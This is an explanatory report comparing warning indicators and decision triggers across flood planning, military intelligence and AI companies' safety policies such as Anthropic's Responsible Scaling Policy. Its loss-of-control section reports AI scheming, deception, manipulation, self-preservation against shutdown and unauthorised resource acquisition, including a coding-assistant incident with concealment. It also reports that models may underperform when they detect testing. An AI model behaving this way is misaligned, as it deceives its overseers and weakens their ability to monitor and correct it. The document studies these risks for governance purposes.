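A good signal helps only if somebody acts on it. Haasnoot and colleagues showed students and water professionals simulated river flows in stages, and asked after each stage whether they would act. They also ran more than 50 sessions of a game in which participants managed an imaginary river. Most people waited for a flood and then spent heavily. In one session with analysts from the Dutch national programme, 50 years passed without serious flooding, and a participant concluded that nothing was happening. Two extreme floods followed within the next decade. These were exercises, but Haasnoot and colleagues note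 that water management in the Rhine delta had mostly changed in the same way over the past century.

### The Thames plan after ten years

The Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which the Environment Agency and its partners published in 2012, is one of the few adaptive plans old enough to have gone through a full review. The Agency checks ten indicators every five years and reviews the whole plan every ten. One of the plan's failure points is a limit on how often the Thames Barrier closes, because frequent closures make it harder to maintain. The Agency set the limit at an average of 50 closures a year. Over nearly 40 years the Barrier closed almost 200 times, or about five times a year. This is well below the limit, so the Agency uses projected high tides to estimate when the Barrier will reach it.

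The monitoring results in the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) show that the sea at Southend rose by about 1.4 millimetres a year between 1911 and 2018, but by 3.6 millimetres a year between 1990 and 2018. River flows also seemed to be increasing, but the Agency could not tell whether the increase was lasting or due to chance.

The Environment Agency later brought two deadlines forward, according to its *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*. The deadline for raising defences upstream of the Barrier moved from 2065 to 2050, and the deadline for choosing the Barrier's successor moved from 2050 to 2040. The successor still has to be ready by 2070, so the Agency had in effect decided that 20 years was too short a lead time. It also raised the planning time for defences downstream from five years to between 10 and 15, but kept their 2040 deadline.

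The original plan rated two options as most favourable, upgrading the present Barrier or building a new one at Long Reach. An economic review has since found that the costs and benefits of all the options had become much closer, so the Agency is keeping every option open until the decision and will reassess them by 2030.

Observations played a smaller part in these changes than the theory might suggest, and no measurement crossed a trigger that automatically moved a date. The Agency chose to plan for the highest rate of sea-level rise in new national climate projections, published in 2018. The measured acceleration made that choice easier to defend, but the review also drew on economics and comments from partners. The regular timetable may have been the most useful part of the plan, because it made officials look at all this evidence together. The timetable has slipped a little. The Agency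 had promised the updated plan for 2022 and published it in April 2023. Its *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* page shows that it added a summary of the 15-year monitoring review, planned for 2025, in August 2026.

### The Dutch Delta Programme

The Delta Programme, the Netherlands' national plan for floods and fresh water, reviews its strategy every six years. It also appointed a Signal Group of ten experts on climate, water and the economy to watch for developments that might require a change sooner. The group soon gave early warnings about faster sea-level rise and heavier rainfall. Haasnoot and colleagues, one of whom worked for the programme's commissioner, report that by 2018 the sea-level warning had led to more research but had not changed the plan or sped it up. That is a reasonable response to an early signal, which is meant to start preparation, but it does not show whether a stronger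 signal would lead to a costly decision.

The programme did not set numerical triggers for most signposts. Its experts looked for a trend or a change in frequency, which leaves more to judgement than a fixed threshold does. Some of those consulted doubted that the programme needed a separate warning system, because it already used scenarios and regular reviews.

Hermans, Haasnoot and colleagues (2017), in *Designing monitoring arrangements for collaborative learning about adaptation pathways*, warn that organisations often fail to carry out adaptive plans as written, or adopt only the smaller measures. Monitoring can also become a routine that produces reports nobody learns from. They describe a water company that required central approval for replacements above a certain cost. Its engineers avoided the rule by ordering the parts separately, which anyone monitoring only large orders would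 have missed. This made repairs quicker but more expensive.

### What carries over to AI

The backward calculation works for any policy with a failure point and a lead time. In the earlier example of a government that sells chips to its rival, a halt to exports had to start when the country's lead in AI was nine months. Suppose the alternative is a cyber defence programme that takes two years. If the lead shrinks by half a month every month, the government has to start the programme when the lead is still 18 months. If it waited for the nine-month trigger, it would be too late for the cyber defences.

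A route map would also show which AI policies close off others. A government can begin with limited chip sales and expand them later, but it cannot easily recover chips it has already delivered. No one can recall an open-weight model once it is released. Refusing to sell chips may also have lasting effects if it leads a rival to build a chip industry that outlasts the controls. Planners could mark these hard-to-reverse steps on the map and require a deliberate decision before each one.

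The Rhine results suggest watching steady measures early in the chain of causes, such as the computing power available to a rival, as well as dramatic events such as the release of a surprisingly good model. Several measures together should give a stronger signal, provided that they don't share errors. Tests of AI models may share errors, as the stations near the Afsluitdijk do, because a model trained to do well on one test may do well on similar ones for the same reason.

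The timescales apply much less well to AI. A clear signal took decades to appear in average summer flow, and the Thames plan has five years between checks. In the chip example, a nine-month lead would disappear in 18 months. A government would need to review its AI signposts several times a year, and would have far fewer observations on which to base each decision.

Water planners can also estimate how often a trigger will be wrong, because they have long records, including more than a century of measurements at Southend, and physical models that can simulate a river or a dam at its failure point. Nobody has a comparable model of how a rival catches up in AI, so any error rate for an AI trigger would rest largely on judgement. A rival, unlike the sea, may also react to the chosen threshold by manipulating the signpost, a problem more familiar to intelligence analysts than to water engineers.

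## What has intelligence warning learned about indicators?

Intelligence analysts watch opponents who hide what they are doing with a method called indications and warning, which dates from the early Cold War. They start with an event they fear, such as a Soviet attack on Western Europe, and work backwards to the steps an attacker would have to take first, such as moving ammunition and fuel near the front and calling up reservists. Each step becomes an indicator. Analysts look for evidence that any of these steps is under way, and warn the government if the evidence points to an attack.

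Cynthia Grabo, who specialised in warning for the American government from 1949 to 1980, describes the method in *Anticipating Surprise* (2002), a shortened version of her once-secret textbook. She distinguishes an indicator, which is a step an opponent may take, from an indication, which is evidence that the step is happening. The evidence can be something that doesn't happen, such as a leader failing to make a planned trip.

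### Building and using the list

American agencies drew up their first indicator lists in about 1948, with the Soviet Union in mind. Analysts considered what any country must do before a war, what they knew of the opponent's military doctrine, and how the opponent had behaved in recent crises. Grabo thought that theory could not replace a real case. Analysts learned so much about Soviet mobilisation from the 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia that they revised their lists.

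Indicator lists grew long because collectors needed something more specific to look for than "mobilisation". Analysts broke that one item into a dozen or more actions. But even in a major crisis, an opponent might take only a small fraction of the listed steps, and collectors would see only some of those. A government that waited to see most of the listed steps would probably wait too long.

Analysts once sorted indicators into long-range, intermediate and short-range groups, hoping to tell how close an attack was. Experience showed that this could be dangerously misleading. An opponent can pause, hurry or skip a step, whereas a rising sea level usually passes a low threshold before a high one. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had moved to the border in early May and waited there for more than three months. The Soviet army took only days to prepare before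 it crushed the Hungarian revolt in 1956.

Signs of an attack may even become rarer just before it begins, so an analyst who reads only the latest reports may think the danger has passed. Grabo's remedy was a chronology that lists events by the date they happened, however late the reports arrived. Events that seemed unrelated when analysts first heard of them may then form a pattern.

Some warning systems use a scale, such as the United Kingdom's terrorism threat level, which runs from low to critical. The analysts Grabo describes gave the government a written judgement, and she wrote that "the mere ticking off of items" had never produced a warning and never would. She compared the process to a trial, in which the side with more evidence can still lose. Policymakers also have to receive the judgement and recognise it as a warning, which they may not if it is buried in a long report.

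### Signals and noise at Pearl Harbor

Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 book on the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor explains how a government can have plenty of evidence and still be unprepared. Wohlstetter called evidence that points to a particular danger a "signal" and the mass of irrelevant or contradictory evidence around it "noise". According to RAND's *Roberta Wohlstetter* (2019), her theory was that the Americans did not see the signals amid the noise. The signals were easy to pick out afterwards, because people knew what to look for.

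*The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) describes several of these signals. In December 1940, an admiral in Hawaii warned that Japan's first attack would probably be an air raid on Pearl Harbor. A year later the Navy learned that Japanese diplomats were burning their codes, but it did not tell the Army's intelligence staff in Hawaii. The Japanese fleet kept radio silence as it approached, and an American naval intelligence officer assumed that its carriers were still in home waters. About an hour before the attack, radar operators reported aircraft heading for the island, but the officer on duty thought they were American bombers.

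On 27 November 1941, ten days before the attack on Pearl Harbor, the Navy in Washington told commanders to consider its message a "war warning" and to carry out "an appropriate defensive deployment". But the message, reproduced in *Pearl Harbor Warnings*, warned of landings in South-East Asia and left the commanders to decide what was appropriate.

In a foreword to Wohlstetter's book, quoted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), the economist Thomas Schelling called Pearl Harbor a "supremely ordinary blunder" by a well-informed government. He thought people tend to wait until they are sure it is time to act, which is usually too late. Even certainty may not be enough, since American commanders in the Philippines heard about Pearl Harbor some nine hours before Japanese aircraft reached them and still lost much of their air force on the ground.

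### Leaders who had a warning

Richard Betts, a political scientist, argued in the late 1970s and early 1980s that the most serious mistakes usually happen after analysts have done their work, when leaders disbelieve a warning or put off responding to it. Delay may be sensible, because mobilising an army is expensive and could provoke the attack it is meant to deter. Betts also doubted that reforms could solve the problem, because a system that gives warnings more readily will give more false alarms, and leaders will learn to ignore it.

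China's entry into the Korean War fits this account. As Grabo tells it, Chinese officials told India's ambassador on 3 October 1950 that China would intervene if American and United Nations forces crossed the 38th parallel, the line that had divided North and South Korea. Those forces detected Chinese troops in Korea in late October. By 15 November an American intelligence committee had issued a warning that Grabo considers substantial, although it could have been clearer. Nobody halted the advance towards the Chinese border or prepared defences, and China launched a massive offensive on 26 November. Grabo attributes the failure partly to General Douglas MacArthur, the commander in Korea, who was unwilling to listen to Washington.

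### Israel in 1973

Before the Yom Kippur War, Israel had a plan that resembled a trigger. Israel relied heavily on reservists and intended to call them up at least two days before a war. Copple explains that Israeli planners expected Egypt's visible preparations to give them 48 hours of unambiguous warning.

Israeli intelligence officers also had a fixed idea, known as "the Concept", of when Egypt would be ready to fight. They believed Egypt would not attack until it had aircraft for long-range strikes and enough Scud missiles to deter an Israeli counterattack deep inside Egypt. They also expected Egypt to follow its Soviet-style doctrine and start a war by bombing Israeli airfields. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, therefore watched Egypt's airfields and concluded that its air force could not act before the winter. This was the right indicator for a bombing campaign, but Egypt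 had abandoned that plan because it would lose too many aircraft, and instead planned to send ground forces across the Suez Canal first.

Egypt also made its preparations look routine. From the late 1960s it held yearly exercises near the canal, so Israeli analysts grew used to seeing troops there. About a week before the war it called up reservists, supposedly for another exercise, and on 4 October it announced that it was releasing 20,000 of them.

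False alarms helped Egypt too. In the spring of 1973, Israel saw signs of a coming attack and raised its readiness and called up some reservists, although Zeira thought war unlikely. No attack came, and earlier scares had also passed without a war, so Zeira's advice carried more weight when he again played down the danger that autumn.

Israeli commanders recognised the threat only on 5 October and began a partial call-up the next morning, a few hours before Egypt and Syria attacked. American analysts also misjudged the situation. An official review, quoted by Batchelder in *Combating Surprise*, called their analysis "starkly" wrong.

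The call-up depended on analysts concluding that war was coming, so it was only as reliable as their judgement. Israel could instead have promised to mobilise whenever Egypt massed a certain number of troops at the canal. That rule might have had the army ready in October 1973, but it would also have triggered mobilisation during large exercises. Egypt could have worn Israel down by holding more exercises.

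After the war, an Israeli commission recommended more room for dissent within the intelligence services. Fifty years later, the services made a similar mistake. Israeli officials had Hamas's plan for the October 2023 attack more than a year in advance but dismissed it as beyond the group's abilities.

### Ukraine in 2022

American and British intelligence services warned their governments about Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine three months in advance. Copple describes how the evidence grew. Russia openly stated its claims to Ukrainian territory, then moved large forces from its central and western military districts towards the border. On 19 February 2022, five days before the invasion, it was setting up field hospitals nearby.

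Governments responded differently. The United States and Britain sent weapons, published some of their intelligence and threatened sanctions, though President Biden ruled out sending American troops to fight. French and German leaders did not believe Vladimir Putin was serious, and the invasion took them by surprise. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when it began. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had asked Western leaders in January not to spread panic, which was hurting the economy. He ordered a general mobilisation only on the day of the invasion.

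The Americans were right about Russia's intentions but overestimated its army, and many officials expected Kyiv to fall within days. Grabo had noticed in Vietnam and Laos that analysts could sometimes judge an enemy's intentions more easily than its ability to carry them out.

*Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) argues that warnings fall on a spectrum between success and failure. The Ukraine warning gave some governments time to prepare, but it did not persuade every ally or prevent the war. Countries that agree on a signpost for AI might similarly disagree about what a change in it means.

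### Warning levels for loss of control over AI

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has applied the method to the danger that people lose control of an AI system. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, define this as a hypothetical state in which a system departs so far from its authorised limits that its operator can no longer prevent, contain or reverse unwanted results. They drew on four closed meetings with AI companies, researchers and policy experts, and proposed seven indicators:

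- scheming, in which a system covertly pursues the wrong goals while appearing to comply
- manipulation, such as exploiting vulnerable users or influencing the system's operators
- deception, which means systematically creating false beliefs in people
- self-preservation, such as resisting shutdown or correction
- unauthorised acquisition of resources, such as access to restricted networks
- goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that works in training but causes harm in new situations
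- drift, a gradual loss of safe behaviour after release

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues found indications of all seven across laboratory experiments, academic research and commercial use. Some of the experiments put models in artificial situations designed to reveal such behaviour, so they show what a model can do more clearly than how often it will do it. The proposed scale has six levels:

| Level | What observers have seen |
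|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications in research, testing or everyday use |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Several studies pointing to the same indicator, or isolated incidents in everyday use |
| 3, high | Consistent patterns across different uses, or two or more indicators together |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
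| 5, emergency | Control has broken down, corrective measures do not work and harm is occurring on a large scale |

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not formally say which level applies now. Their evidence seems to rule out levels 0 and 1, because it includes incidents in everyday use, but it does not settle which higher level applies. They link one 2025 incident involving a commercial coding assistant to three indicators (deception, self-preservation and scheming). It would fit level 2 as an isolated incident, but it also combined multiple indicators with concealment and harm, all of which are in the description of level 4. Without a rule for how many conditions must hold, two careful readers could place the same incident two levels apart.

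The scale is meant to help companies and governments agree on responses before the danger grows, but its table only describes the levels and doesn't require anyone to act at any of them. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues leave practical measures to later publications. They also warn that by level 4 the systems may already be in wide use and people may have too little time to intervene. An effective response would therefore have to begin at a lower level, on weaker evidence.

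The AI list is also based on less experience than the military lists. Analysts could study how the Soviet army had gone to war, but nobody has seen a large-scale loss of control over AI, so nobody knows which behaviours would come first. A system could also do serious harm without showing all seven. The older method may work better for tracking a rival's progress in AI, because training much larger models takes chips, electricity and data centres. A rival has to acquire these beforehand, although it may try to conceal them.

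### Should a warning oblige anyone to act?

Leaders who receive an intelligence warning are free to do nothing, so a warning alone commits a government only to watching for danger. A trigger obliges leaders to act, or at least to make a decision.

A trigger needs evidence that officials can show to other people. In September 1962 American intelligence judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put strategic missiles in Cuba. Grabo argues that the opposite judgement would not have helped President Kennedy much, because he needed proof to confront Moscow and justify his actions to the public. Officials would likewise find it easier to defend acting on a rival's score on an agreed test than on a belief that the rival is about to overtake their country in AI.

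Even experts may struggle to agree on what would count as proof. Copple recalls a planning meeting at which American officers tried for more than 90 minutes to define "unambiguous warning" and ended up disagreeing more than when they began.

Warning specialists have good reasons to leave the decision to people. Every crisis includes steps missing from the list of indicators, and troop movements that look like preparations for war may be an exercise. An opponent who knows the rule can stay just below the threshold, or cross it on purpose to provoke a costly reaction. A response can also do harm even when the warning is correct. Grabo thought a NATO alert over Czechoslovakia in 1968 might have been counterproductive.

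Supporters of firmer triggers can reply that warnings have often failed because people had discretion. After the invasion of Czechoslovakia, Grabo asked a senior intelligence officer why nobody had firmly said that an invasion was probable. He said they feared being wrong. Analysts usually suffer more for a false alarm than for missing a real attack.

Standards of evidence also change with the mood. Some of the officials most surprised by the invasion began to worry that the Soviet Union would invade Romania next, although there was almost no sign of Soviet troops gathering on the Romanian border. A threshold written down in advance would at least have stayed the same after the invasion.

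But famous failures give a one-sided picture of discretion. A surprise attack leads to inquiries and books, while a leader who rightly ignores a weak warning attracts little attention. Grabo estimated that things are normal about 95% of the time, so an analyst who always reported that nothing was happening would usually be right. She and most of her colleagues still preferred several false alarms to one missed attack. Whether that preference is sound depends on how much harm each error does and how long a response takes. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* includes both factors in its mathematical model.

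Copple recommends that military planners stop relying on unambiguous warning and prepare to act on ambiguous evidence. A government could do this without making every response automatic. A sharp rise in a rival's computing power might automatically start an inspection of chip exports, because an inspection is cheap and easy to stop. A halt to sales could stay under a review trigger, and ministers would publish their decision, leaving a record of how they had treated the warning. No such record exists for the warning of 15 November 1950, and Grabo wrote that nobody could say who had read it or how many had believed it.

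## What happened to the if-then commitments of AI companies?

An if-then commitment is a developer's promise to have particular safeguards in place if an AI model has a particular dangerous capability, and to delay the model if they are not. The model may not exist yet when the developer makes the promise. AI companies have published such commitments since 2023, and some have had to decide whether their own models had crossed a threshold. Their experience shows how published triggers work when the companies that write them also have to act on them.

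### How an if-then commitment works

Holden Karnofsky worked on if-then commitments in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, his 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, explains that a commitment starts with a tripwire, his term for a dangerous capability. In his example, the tripwire is the ability to give someone a substantial chance, such as more than 10%, of making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon that could cause a catastrophe. Karnofsky imagines a person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise.

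The developer then needs a test for the capability. In an ideal experiment, one group of amateurs would try to make the weapon with the model's help and another group without it. Nobody could run that experiment, but researchers could substitute a harmless organism that is about as hard to work with. Such trials are slow and expensive, so companies mostly began with quick tests of knowledge. A model that does badly on these is unlikely to give useful advice, but one that does well might still be little help in a laboratory.

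Quick tests therefore become less informative as models improve. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) proposed that developers also design "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could run within a year or so. A model that passed these might still be harmless, but nobody would have a practical way to find out. He thought developers should then assume the model might well have the dangerous capability, and act accordingly.

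The commitment also names the safeguards. In the weapons example, the developer must reliably prevent even determined users from getting the dangerous advice, and must make it very unlikely that terrorists could obtain the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). A developer that can't meet these conditions should not release the model or even store it. It would probably have to pause development once tests suggested that the tripwire was near. Being able to stop training when safeguards are late is an advantage over water planners such as the Environment Agency, which can't hold back the sea until its defences are ready.

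Karnofsky was writing for governments as well as companies. He suggested that government AI safety institutes advise on where the tripwires should be, and that regulators eventually enforce the commitments that had proved practical. He did not expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. He also thought that people who disagreed about when, or whether, dangerous models would arrive could agree on if-then commitments, because these would require little more than some testing until such models arrived, and safeguards once they did.

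Tripwires were meant for serious dangers that would take a lot of preparation to prevent. Karnofsky looked for threats with a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion of damage, or at least some real chance of causing more than $100 billion. His six candidates covered weapons, persuasion, hacking and the automation of AI research.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first company framework of this kind in September 2023. Its Responsible Scaling Policy grouped safeguards into a series of AI Safety Levels, modelled loosely on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. When a model reached a capability threshold, the company had to move up a level, and it promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't. It described the second and third levels in detail but left the higher ones largely undefined until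 it knew more about the models they would apply to.

Williams and Freund recount in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the first version of the policy already let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer bringing the world close to catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, made the exception much broader by letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection.

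The company also made smaller changes. Anthropic (2026) admits in its public record of the policy's versions that during the first year it finished one round of tests three days late, and that some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The second version extended the interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed work. In May 2025 the company made what it called a minor revision, narrowing the third level's security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders.

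The same month, Anthropic activated the third level for Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, but it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that more than nine months later, after a well-resourced randomised trial, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. (Karnofsky had joined Anthropic full time in January 2025 to work mainly on the policy.)

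Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in judging whether its models are safe. The models did so well on most of the tests it could run quickly that those tests could no longer show that a model was safe. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the trials finished.

The trials that did produce numbers were hard to interpret. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's trials with experts, help from Claude Opus 4 raised scores on laboratory protocols by a factor of 1.82. Opus 4.5 reached 1.97, just below the factor of two that the company had chosen in advance as a signal. Testers then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and the company gave no margins of error, so the differences may be noise. A model may also do worse when it detects that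 it is being tested.

The commitment did change Anthropic's behavior. The company built filters that screen users' questions and the model's answers for help with weapons. Karnofsky believes it would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to break its rules) without something very like the policy. The work involved many departments with other priorities, and a written requirement helped coordinate them. He is unsure whether it was worth the effort. His account comes from inside the company, but the filters are a definite result. Anthropic says some competitors have since introduced similar ones.

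### Why Anthropic removed the promise

Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the promise to pause. Anthropic gave three main reasons. Ambiguous test results had made it hard to persuade anyone else that the risks were serious. Governments had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth, so the company no longer expected them to act just because a model had crossed a threshold. Finally, the company could not meet the requirements of the higher levels alone. It cited a RAND report which found that the strongest security standard for model weights was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

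Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, adds that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect the weights from foreign states by then without a pause that might last years, or something with a similar effect. He also thought the old policy distorted the company's judgement, because staff knew that a finding of danger could halt the business and so had a reason to avoid reaching one.

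Competition made a pause even less attractive. Anthropic argued that if it stopped while others continued, less responsible developers could take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Karnofsky expected some rivals to treat a pause as an opportunity, and he feared that Anthropic would merely look alarmist.

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep its third-level protections against chemical and biological weapons. Protection against theft by foreign states is now a recommendation for the industry. Every three to six months, Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report, which assesses the overall danger from its models and explains why it has decided to proceed. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals that it doesn't treat as binding.

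One goal in Anthropic's roadmap was to build an internal system that could find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its public reward scheme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) gives a target date of 1 January 2027 and records that the company met the goal on 6 October 2026. The goal had a clear measure and a deadline, which many thresholds lack. But Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result itself, and missing the goal would not have required it to delay any model.

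### Did Anthropic break a commitment?

Several readers of Karnofsky's account on the forum LessWrong thought so. One wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy was an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. Another said that people had relied on the promise when making career decisions. Critics argued that a promise the company could change at any time had never been a commitment.

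Karnofsky replied that a voluntary pause had never been one of his main aims, and that he had always expected major revisions to such a new kind of policy. He conceded that the original policy gave too strong an impression of a unilateral commitment. In his 2024 paper he recommended escape clauses and wrote that voluntary promises would not be enough, which supports part of this defence. But he also defined an if-then commitment as including delay, and a reader could reasonably have thought Anthropic's policy included it too.

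Williams and Freund wrote their assessment for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, but it represents only their own views. They first reacted badly to version 3.0 and became more positive as they studied it. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and thought it better for the company to admit this than to leave a promise in place that it would not follow. If Anthropic had left the promise in place and relied on the exit clause, it would have had a reason to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They also welcomed the Risk Reports, which cover some models that the company uses only internally.

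They were still seriously concerned that Anthropic had become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because a report disclosing high risk would attract less attention than a broken promise to pause. They also worried that other companies might copy the weaker commitments without the new reports. Anthropic still largely assesses itself, they said, and it should campaign harder for regulation if it believes that only collective action can solve the problem.

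The critics seem right that Anthropic withdrew something people had relied on, even if the policy's text allowed it to. Anthropic rewrote the policy instead of using the exit clause. It did so before it had found that any model had crossed the higher thresholds, so strictly speaking it never overrode a trigger. A rule against overrides would not have prevented the change unless it also covered amendments.

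### The changing threshold for AI research

Anthropic has rewritten one trigger several times. It concerns AI that speeds up the development of better AI.

| In force from | What a model or the company's progress had to show |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Lower threshold: a model can fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Higher threshold: it can dramatically speed up the growth of AI capability |
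| February 2026 | A model can compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| April 2026 | Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the rate expected without significant help from AI, plausibly because of automated research |
| July 2026 | Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, plausibly because of automated research |

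On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of the two original thresholds, but said that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that a model had done so. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy dropped that threshold. It also dropped the commitment that, once a model crossed the threshold, Anthropic would make a detailed case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. By then, Anthropic had begun writing reports on the risk of sabotage by its most capable models, whether or not they crossed the threshold.

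A weapons threshold changed in a similar way. Anterola and colleagues quote Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.7, where the company said that, on a very literal reading of the threshold, "many models already" gave significant help with novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic thought the wording did not match the danger it had in mind and said it would probably revise it, which it did on 26 May. If the old wording was poor, the revision corrected a false alarm, but an outsider would find it hard to tell such a correction from a retreat from the commitment.

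Other revisions strengthened oversight. Since late April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and the reviewers need its approval. The company also stated more clearly that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists further changes to the rules on redaction and review.

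Anthropic met the research threshold in November, though others thought it might have done so earlier. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed it, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, concluded from it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Four days after her article, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this decision on future models and the overall rate of progress, according to the filing quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). The day before the filing, Anthropic had reported, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model did not meet the threshold.

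METR estimated that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, AP (2026) reported. The policy uses a slightly different comparison, with a baseline from before AI contributed much to research. Outsiders can't easily check the estimate. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

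Under version 3.0, crossing this threshold committed Anthropic to pursue the relevant goals in its roadmap, but not to stop. Yet on 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic had earlier delayed training a new model to better protect its weights (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month*).

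Anthropic therefore delayed its models after dropping its promise to do so. This supports Karnofsky's view that a company can act responsibly without committing itself in advance, but Anthropic can end the pause whenever it likes, and the pause covers only general release. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, though he wants laws that would slow it down.

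### How do OpenAI and Google DeepMind compare?

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), at least 12 companies had published or announced safety frameworks by late 2025, and many of the measures in them were voluntary. Anterola and colleagues cite a METR review of 12 published policies, of which nine contained capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting deployment, and eight gave conditions for halting development.

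The table sets Anthropic's policy as of April 2026 beside OpenAI's framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's of September 2025.

| Company | Trigger for cyberattacks | Trigger for AI research | Role of rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The model removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating them from start to finish | A new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, for several months | The assessment of risk takes account of other developers |
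| Google DeepMind | The model helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Use of the model makes progress substantially faster than in the past | Measures protect society only if other developers provide similar protection |
| Anthropic | None | Double the expected rate of progress, plausibly because of automated research | Many of the stronger safeguards are recommendations for the whole industry |

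OpenAI's trigger for cyberattacks leaves the least to judgment of these, because testers can observe whether a model carries out an attack. Google DeepMind's trigger also requires someone to estimate how much extra harm would result and decide whether it is severe. The same model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. OpenAI also has a higher level, "Critical", for models that can attack well-defended systems without human help. Neither competitor has an equivalent.

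Like Anthropic, OpenAI acted on uncertain evidence. It had no definitive proof that GPT-5 could help novices make biological weapons, but treated the model as if it could. Google DeepMind judged in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the company's threshold for such weapons.

OpenAI's framework gives it more room to loosen its safeguards if rivals do not adopt similar ones. The company considers "marginal risk", the danger a model adds to what other developers have already created. If a rival releases a dangerous model without safeguards, the next such model adds less danger, so its developer can justify weaker safeguards. Each company could in turn use the previous company's release as a justification. Google DeepMind warns that one company can't protect society alone, but this warning does not by itself release it from its safeguards. Another framework, quoted in *Evaluating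 AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), reserves its critical level for models that would "uniquely enable" a threat. Read literally, this could exclude a dangerous model if rival models are equally dangerous.

Two releases in April 2026 show how much the differences between companies' policies matter. Testers gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two of ten. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as crossing its threshold for cyberattacks, added safeguards and started an access programme for trusted users. Mythos Preview also met OpenAI's definition, but Anthropic's policy had no such threshold, so it left precautions to the company's discretion. Anthropic had put off defining a threshold in earlier versions of the policy and dropped the subject in version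 3.0.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds for AI research are closer than they look. Anterola and colleagues compare how much extra progress each one requires. Anthropic's threshold is double the normal speed over a year. If *r* is the normal amount of progress in a year, that adds 2*r* − *r* = *r*. OpenAI's is five times the normal speed for several months. After *m* months, that adds (5*r* − *r*) × *m*/12, which also equals *r* when *m* is three. The two thresholds therefore require the same extra progress if "several months" means three and both companies start from the same normal rate. OpenAI's is harder to reach because the progress has to come sooner.

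Anterola and colleagues propose OpenAI's version as a minimum standard that all three companies should be able to accept. They tested it on Mythos Preview with an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's models had gained 16 points in 134 days, or about 43.6 points a year, compared with 16.4 points a year in an earlier period. Progress was about 2.7 times as fast as before, which is well short of five times but faster than the doubling in Anthropic's own threshold, so a finding can depend heavily on whose threshold one uses. The calculation covers less than five months and can't show whether AI caused the increase.

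### Which of these problems would a state escape?

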